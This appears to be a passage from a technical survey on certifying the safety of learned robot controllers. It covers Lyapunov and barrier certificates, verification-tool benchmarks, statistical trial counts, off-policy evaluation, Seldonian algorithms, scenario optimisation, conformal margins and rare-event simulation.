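With Gaussian noise, no function can fall at every step for every possible disturbance. A supermartingale certificate only has to avoid rising on average. It is a function V that is never negative and satisfies

E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x)

at every state outside a small goal set where the machine could still be safe. If V is at least 100 in all unsafe states and 1 at the start, the machine reaches an unsafe state before the goal set with a probability of at most 1/100. This follows from Ville's inequality, which limits how likely such a quantity is ever to reach a high value, and it holds however long the trial lasts. If V also has to fall by at least some fixed amount on average, the machine cannot avoid both the unsafe states and the goal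 set forever.

The guarantee covers the whole trial, so it is a chance constraint. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) concerns regions with this kind of guarantee. Noise makes the check harder because the tool must bound an average over all possible noise values at every state. The check also requires the noise distribution, and a dangerous controller can pass if the noise model's tails are too thin.

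### How large a system the tools can handle

The most recent results on Lyapunov functions are encouraging. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a neural controller together with a neural Lyapunov function, then verified both with an extended α,β-CROWN. Verification was 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal on the systems they could verify. The learned regions of attraction had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. Such gains look large when measured by volume, since doubling the width of a six-dimensional region multiplies its volume by 64, but a fivefold increase is useful in any dimension.

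A large part of the gain comes from choosing the training states well. In the cart-pole task, the final region of attraction filled less than 1% of the training domain, so almost all randomly chosen states would lie outside it. The method therefore picks states from both sides of the region's estimated boundary. It also enlarges the training domain whenever a successful trajectory passes outside it.

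For an annual comparison of verification tools, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, ran four tools on the same hardware and 12 benchmark problems with neural controllers. The tools compute a set that encloses every state the system can reach from given starting states within a fixed time. If that set contains no unsafe states, the controller is safe for that time, but unlike a Lyapunov function, the result does not cover what happens afterwards. The table shows results for three of the tools on six of the tests.

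| Test | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22.5 s | 7.6 s |
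| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | not verified | no result | not verified |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | not verified |

CORA took 33 seconds to verify a quadrotor controller in a system with 12 state variables, where a grid would have 10²⁴ points, but the question was also much narrower. The quadrotor always starts perfectly level and without rotation, so only its position and velocity vary at the start, and the proof covers 50 control steps. JuliaReach could verify this controller only for starting positions and velocities within 0.004 of zero instead of 0.4, which reduces the six-dimensional volume to a trillionth of the original.

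CORA's running time depends on more than the number of state variables. It needed more than ten times as long for the ordinary navigation controller, which has four state variables, as for the quadrotor, which has more. Robust training, which uses whole sets of states instead of single points, cut CORA's time on the navigation task by a factor of about 180 with a network of the same size.

Frequent control steps also make verification harder, because the enclosure gets a little too large at each step and the errors accumulate. In one benchmark, a cart must balance a pole for ten seconds with an action every fiftieth of a second, which gives the same 500 steps as a trial of the running example. The pole starts almost upright, so the controller doesn't have to swing it up. CORA verified this controller in 227 seconds, but only after the range of each of the four starting variables was shrunk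 to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the volume. CROWN-Reach did not reach a decision.

All the networks had fewer than 1,000 neurons. JuliaReach had become much faster on several benchmarks, but Sasaki and colleagues report that the tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025. The docking task remained unsolved. Its network and dynamics are fairly simple, but its speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft.

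### Why every update reopens the proof

These run times are acceptable for a finished controller, but a learner that must be safe throughout training keeps changing its policy, and a proof for one policy does not cover the next. For example, if an update raised the gain of the pole's controller from 0.5 to 2.5, a small lean x would become −1.3x after one step, and the pole would swing back and forth with growing lean, even though the controller had been proved safe at the old gain.

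If a learner updates its policy 1,000 times and each version needs a check like the one for the quadrotor, the checks would add about nine hours at CORA's speed or 40 days at CROWN-Reach's. Each check would also have to succeed, and nothing in ordinary training makes that likely.

New data also change the set of dynamics that the proof has to cover. If the data only narrow the confidence band, old proofs remain valid because they already cover every function in the narrower band. In their theory, Berkenkamp and colleagues keep the band from widening by using only the overlap of all the bands so far. In practice, learners often refit the kernel's length-scale and noise level. The new band can then be wider than the old one or lie partly outside it, and the learner has to repeat the proof. The formula also gets longer with each trial, since the GP's mean contains one term per recorded step.

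Even a flawless proof applies only to the model. It carries over to the machine if the true dynamics lie inside the band, so if the band is calibrated to contain them with 95% probability, the proof cannot support more than 95% confidence. Details that the band doesn't cover, such as timing, matter too. On the single-pendulum benchmark, three of the tools in *ARCH-COMP26* proved that the controller meets its specification. The fourth, immrax, found a violation with the same network because it models the controller as reacting continuously, when it actually reacts every 0.05 seconds. Such a simplification can also make an unsafe controller pass.

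### Verifying less, or less often

One remedy is to train the policy so that it is easy to verify. In counterexample-guided training, a search looks for states where V does not fall, and the learner trains on these states until the search finds no more. A final proof is still needed, and the resulting network may be hard to verify. Certified training instead adjusts the policy and the certificate to raise the verifier's lower bound on the decrease of V over each box, and splits boxes where that bound stays negative. Li and colleagues report that verification of a controller for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane was five times faster after certified training than after counterexample-guided training.

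Certified training restricts the choice of policies. It excludes a controller that is safe and performs very well if the verifier's bounds are too loose to prove that the controller is safe. Training also takes longer, because each update requires computing bounds over many boxes instead of predictions at single points.

A second approach reuses the results of earlier checks. If V falls throughout a box, it does so whatever size the learner later chooses for the region. The 2025 method of Li and colleagues adjusts the region during the check, whereas earlier methods repeated the whole check for each candidate size. A proof can also remain valid after a small policy update. If V falls by at least F everywhere in a box, and an update changes the action there by less than F/(L_V·L_f), then V still falls. At a lean of 0.9, the pole's V falls by 0.02, and changing the action changes the next lean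 by the same amount. The new action can therefore differ from the old one by anything less than 0.02, which is a tenth of the motor's maximum push. The learner then has to recheck only the boxes where the change isn't below the box's limit.

Reusing an earlier proof saves the most work when the learner changes the controller little. Small updates still use up the margin as they accumulate, so the learner must track the total change since the last full proof. Near the boundary of the region the margin is close to zero, so almost any update there requires a new check.

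The third option is to verify only the safety filter. For a barrier function, this only requires that every state in the region has at least one permitted action that keeps h from falling too fast. If the dynamics are linear in the action, the best such action is always at a corner of the permitted range, so a tool only has to try the corners, of which a machine with four motors has 16. The condition doesn't involve the policy, so the learner can change the policy after every trial without affecting the proof. The calculation for the car with h = D − v²/12 verifies a filter in this way, and it holds for any driving policy as long as the filter brakes in time.

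The proof then depends on the filter staying in place and on a valid h, which someone has to find first. Any update that widens or shifts the model's band still requires a new check. Because the proof no longer involves the policy, it cannot show that the policy achieves anything; a car that stays parked 100 metres from the wall also meets the safety condition.

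## Testing a learned controller by repeated trials

Unlike a proof, a trial tests the whole machine, including delays and worn bearings that nobody modelled, but only under the conditions present during that trial. To learn about other conditions, the tester has to draw each trial's conditions at random from those in which the machine will be used, and treat the results as a statistical sample.

### What a run of clean trials shows

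Suppose a controller fails in a share p of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is at most 5%, a clean run rules out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence. This requires

n ≥ ln 0.05/ln(1 − p),

which is about 3/p when p is small. The last column of the table assumes that each trial on the cart takes ten seconds plus half a minute to reset.

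| Failure rate to rule out | Trials if none fails | Trials if one fails | Time on the cart if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 19 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 3.3 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 33 hours |

After 15 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives limits of 13.9% for 20 clean trials and 5.8% for 50. AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 of its trials, so it could still fail about once in 17 attempts. Accepting 90% confidence reduces the number of trials needed only a little. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying finished policies, needs about 45 clean episodes to rule out a 5% failure rate at that level, compared with 59 at 95%.

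None of these numbers depends on how the controller learned, so testing a data-efficient learner can take far more trials than training it. PILCO, for example, needed at most ten trials to learn the swing-up on the real cart, but showing that its policy fails less than once in a thousand trials would take about 3,000.

A controller also has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. If its true failure rate is 0.1%, it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in the 299 trials intended to rule out a 1% failure rate. After a failure, the tester can't keep running trials until the results meet the target, because each extra check is another chance to pass by luck. If an engineer repairs the controller after a failure, the count starts again from zero.

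Comparing two controllers also takes many trials. *Physical AI* gives a figure of about 356 trials per policy to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one, at a 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It also describes a sequential test that reduces the number of trials by up to 32% by letting the tester stop early while still controlling the error rate.

These calculations assume independent trials, but *Physical AI* warns that robot trials can be correlated when they share a setup or operator. If a car makes 299 emergency stops on one dry afternoon, the tester has no trials on wet roads.

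### Why training trials rarely count

A learner may have recorded hundreds of trials by the time it finishes, but most of them tested earlier policies, and the final policy may have run only once or not at all.

Trials of the final policy are also misleading if the learner used them to choose that policy, just as SafePen's search tends to pick policies whose risk the model underestimates. Suppose an engineer tries 20 controller settings 15 times each, and every setting has a true failure rate of 18%. Each setting has about a 5% chance of no failures, so the chance that at least one setting has none is about 65%. Taken alone, 15 trials without a failure would appear to rule out failure rates above 18% with 95% confidence.

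The remedy is to freeze the policy and then run new trials. These are expensive and may be dangerous, so researchers have looked for ways to test a new policy on existing data.

### Testing a new policy on old data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from trials of an old one. It gives more weight to trials in which the old policy happened to act as the new one would. The importance weight of a trial with T steps is

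w = [π_new(u₁|x₁)/π_old(u₁|x₁)] · … · [π_new(u_T|x_T)/π_old(u_T|x_T)],

where π(u|x) is the probability, or probability density, with which a policy chooses action u in state x. The average of w times the trial's total reward is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected reward. The calculation needs no dynamics model, because both policies act on the same machine and the unknown dynamics cancel out of the ratio.

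*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turns this estimate into a lower confidence bound, so a tester can reject a poor policy without running it. The same approach can give an upper bound on expected cost.

Importance weighting requires that the old policy chose its actions with enough randomness to have some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. PILCO's policy always applies the same force in the same state, so its trials cannot provide importance weights for a policy that would apply a different force.

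More generally, long trials make it hard to evaluate a new policy by reweighting trials of an old one. Suppose both policies add Gaussian randomness to the force, and the new policy shifts the average force by 0.14 standard deviations in every state. This is about as much as Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) allows in one update with δ = 0.01. For a single step, the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities is typically within about 15% of 1. A trial's weight is the product of these ratios. After 500 steps, half of all trials have a weight below 0.007, while a very few have weights in the hundreds or thousands and dominate the average. By a common rule of thumb, about 22,000 trials of the old policy are then needed to match one trial of the new policy. With 50 steps per trial, fewer than three would be enough.

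Strict confidence bounds must allow for rare trials with very large importance weights. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) notes that these weights have fat tails even for simple Gaussian policies, which makes some standard inequalities hard to apply. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) reports a comparison in which the bound of Thomas and colleagues stayed close to zero on small samples, and notes that a tight bound can require ten million trajectories.

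Approximate bounds need less data. According to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), estimating the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the recorded trials can improve data efficiency by an order of magnitude. But such a bound may fail more often than its stated confidence implies, especially if the recorded trials contain no example of a rare accident.

### Keeping some data for a final check

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), built a test of this kind into the learning algorithm itself. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a fictional character. The algorithm works in three steps:

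1. Divide the recorded data into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a candidate policy that should perform well and is likely to pass the safety test.
3. Use the other part to compute a confidence bound on the candidate's undesirable behaviour. Return the candidate if the bound is acceptable, and otherwise return "no solution found".

The safety test uses data that played no part in choosing the candidate, so the choice does not bias the result. The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, where g ≤ 0 is acceptable, and the probability of returning a policy with g > 0 is at most δ. For reinforcement learning, the user only needs a way to score how undesirable a recorded trial was.

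Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets the insulin dose before each meal. The undesirable outcome was an increase in low blood sugar compared with the initial policy. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that caused such an increase, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 repetitions, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. The small number of meals in a day probably helped, because each importance weight was a product of only a few ratios. The guarantee covers the average amount of low blood sugar, so it does not rule out a dangerous episode on a particular day.

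Repeating the test weakens the guarantee. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, used a similar test at every policy update. It originally stated that the chance of ever accepting a bad policy over k updates was at most 2δ, where δ is the error limit for each test. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ = 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 updates. Keeping the total risk at 5% over those 20 updates would require a limit of 0.25% per test, which takes more data.

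### Choosing a safety margin from sampled trials

Scenario optimisation uses sampled conditions to choose a design rather than to test a finished one. For the car, an engineer could measure the stopping distance from 20 metres per second under N randomly drawn road conditions and choose the smallest allowance that would have been enough in all of them. This guarantees, with confidence 1 − β, that the allowance is too short in at most a share ε of all conditions. The guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution of conditions (*Zono-Conformal Prediction*, 2025).

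If the design has d adjustable numbers and the optimisation problem is convex, N has to be large enough that

Σᵢ C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i conditions out of N. For d = 1 this is (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, the formula for clean trials, so an ε of 1% again takes 299 samples at 95% confidence. For d = 2 it takes 473, as many as a test with one failure. Each additional adjustable number costs as much as one more failure, because the optimiser can use it to fit the design to the sampled conditions. For the 305 parameters of PILCO's cart policy, the formula would require more than 33,000 samples, and it would not even apply, because that problem is not convex.

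Conformal prediction also chooses a margin from samples. The tester runs n calibration trials with a fixed policy and gives each a score, such as the largest error of the dynamics model during the trial. The margin r is the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. If a new trial comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it is at most r with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 trials and α = 10%, r is the 90th smallest score. If the policy is safe for every model error up to r, it is then safe in a new trial with probability at least 90%.

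For α = 1%, 99 calibration trials are enough, compared with 299 before, but this guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. Any one set has a 37% chance of giving a margin that more than 1% of future trials exceed. Reducing that chance to 5% again takes 299 trials. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) proves that conformal prediction and scenario optimisation give identical estimates of the states a system can reach if the user sets both up for the same ε and confidence.

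### When the margin changes the policy

Neither guarantee automatically carries over to a new policy, because a new policy visits different states and takes different actions. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which adding a conformal margin to a safe policy makes it unsafe.

A machine starts at some x between 0 and 1 and must not go below 0. In the learned model, x changes at the rate u, where u is the action, but the true rate is −(1 + x)·u, so a positive action moves the machine towards the limit instead of away from it. The calibration policy always applies u = −0.3, which happens to be safe. In 90% of its two-second trials, the model error stays below 1.34.

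With a margin of 1.34 and the decay rate in the example, a barrier filter now requires u to be at least 1.34 − 0.5x, so the action is between 0.84 and 1.34 instead of −0.3. The real machine crosses the limit in less than a second from every starting point. The model error is at least 2.5 with these larger actions, but no such errors appeared in the calibration trials because those trials didn't include actions this large.

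Recalibrating after each policy update is not enough, because the new margin changes the policy again. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore add an allowance for the next change. If q is the margin computed from the latest trials and r_old the margin in use, the next margin must satisfy

r_new ≥ q + κ·|r_new − r_old|,

where κ bounds how much the scores can rise when the margin changes. In a quadcopter simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, the first margin was 8 metres, the trials gave q = 1.31 metres, and κ was 0.6. The next margin was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 · 8)/1.6, or 3.82 metres, and it took several updates to shrink to about 1 metre.

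The 2026 paper tested the allowance on a simulated robot crossing a maze of 17 round obstacles. The robot's model did not include a disturbance that deflected its motion near the obstacles. The test had 20 rounds, each with 200 calibration trials and 500 test trials. The model error was supposed to stay within the allowance in at least 90% of trials.

| Method | Trials with model error within the margin |
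|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 66.8% |
| Recalibrate every round, no allowance | 87.2% |
| Recalibrate every round, with allowance | 99.8% |

Only the method with the allowance met the target, but the robot stayed safe in every trial with all three methods. The experiment shows that the allowance keeps the margin valid, but it doesn't show that the allowance prevents accidents. The method with the allowance was also more cautious than the target required, partly because it uses the 198th smallest of 200 scores to be 95% confident, while 90% of the scores lie at or below the 180th. The 20 rounds took 4,000 calibration trials, which would be hard to run on a real robot.

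The change of distribution had a larger effect in the 2025 paper's simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. A margin calibrated without this reaction contained the pedestrian's path in almost none of the trials. With the allowance, the share of trials in which the margin contained the path stayed at the 90% target.

The allowance requires an assumption that plain conformal prediction avoids, because the bound κ comes from Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics and the policy. The part of κ that reflects the dynamics can grow exponentially with trial length. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating it from data if it is too conservative, which lowers the confidence somewhat.

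*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids Lipschitz constants by comparing the action probabilities of a new policy with those of a known safe policy, both of which the learner knows exactly. The method limits the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the safe policy's, and uses the safe policy's data to determine how high that limit can be. The paper tests it on tasks such as designing biological molecules, where the learner can score each choice separately. On a robot, each action also affects the states that follow, and the ratios multiply, so a limit of 1.01 per step still allows a ratio of 145 over 500 steps.

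### Simulated trials and rare failures

A simulator can supply trials for testing as well as for training, if the tester corrects for the simulator's errors. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) makes this correction by running some test conditions both in simulation and on the robot. Suppose a policy fails in 4% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 paired trials, the real robot fails five times and the simulated one three times, a difference of 4 percentage points. Adding this difference to the simulated failure rate gives a corrected estimate of 8%.

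The saving depends on how well the simulated results predict the real ones. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that pairing saves up to a quarter of the real trials when the two are highly correlated, and none when the correlation is close to zero. Pairing also helps little with failures the simulator cannot produce. If such a failure occurs in 1% of real trials, there is a 61% chance that it will appear in none of 50 pairs, and the correction would then be zero.

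Even in simulation, rare failures take many trials to find. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that estimating a failure probability of one in a billion by ordinary random sampling may take billions of runs. Rare-event methods sample dangerous conditions more often, then use importance weights to correct for the oversampling.

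For example, a car meets ice in one trial out of 10,000, crashes in half of those trials, and never crashes otherwise. Its crash rate is 1 in 20,000, so 10,000 ordinary simulations would probably contain no crash. If the tester puts ice in half of the simulations, about 2,500 of them end in a crash. Each icy simulation gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the weighted crashes add up to about 0.5 in 10,000 simulations, which is the correct rate of 1 in 20,000. The estimate is typically within about 2% of the true value.

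This works only if the tester knows which conditions to test. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that the method can fail when the chosen conditions leave out part of the real distribution. If the car also crashes in fog and the tester simulates only ice and clear weather, the estimate misses those crashes. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a Gaussian process to search for starting states that lead to failure, and mixes the states it finds with ordinary ones. If half of the runs use the ordinary distribution, no weight can exceed 2, so the confidence bound stays usable even if the search has missed a dangerous region.

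The result is still a failure rate for the simulator. If ice is ten times as common as the tester assumed, the true crash rate is ten times as high. In a simulator that cannot reproduce skidding, like the simple race-car model in the SOOPER experiments, no number of runs will reveal a skid. Failures that the search does find are easier to check, because the tester can recreate the conditions on the real machine, with suitable protection, and a single trial may confirm the problem.
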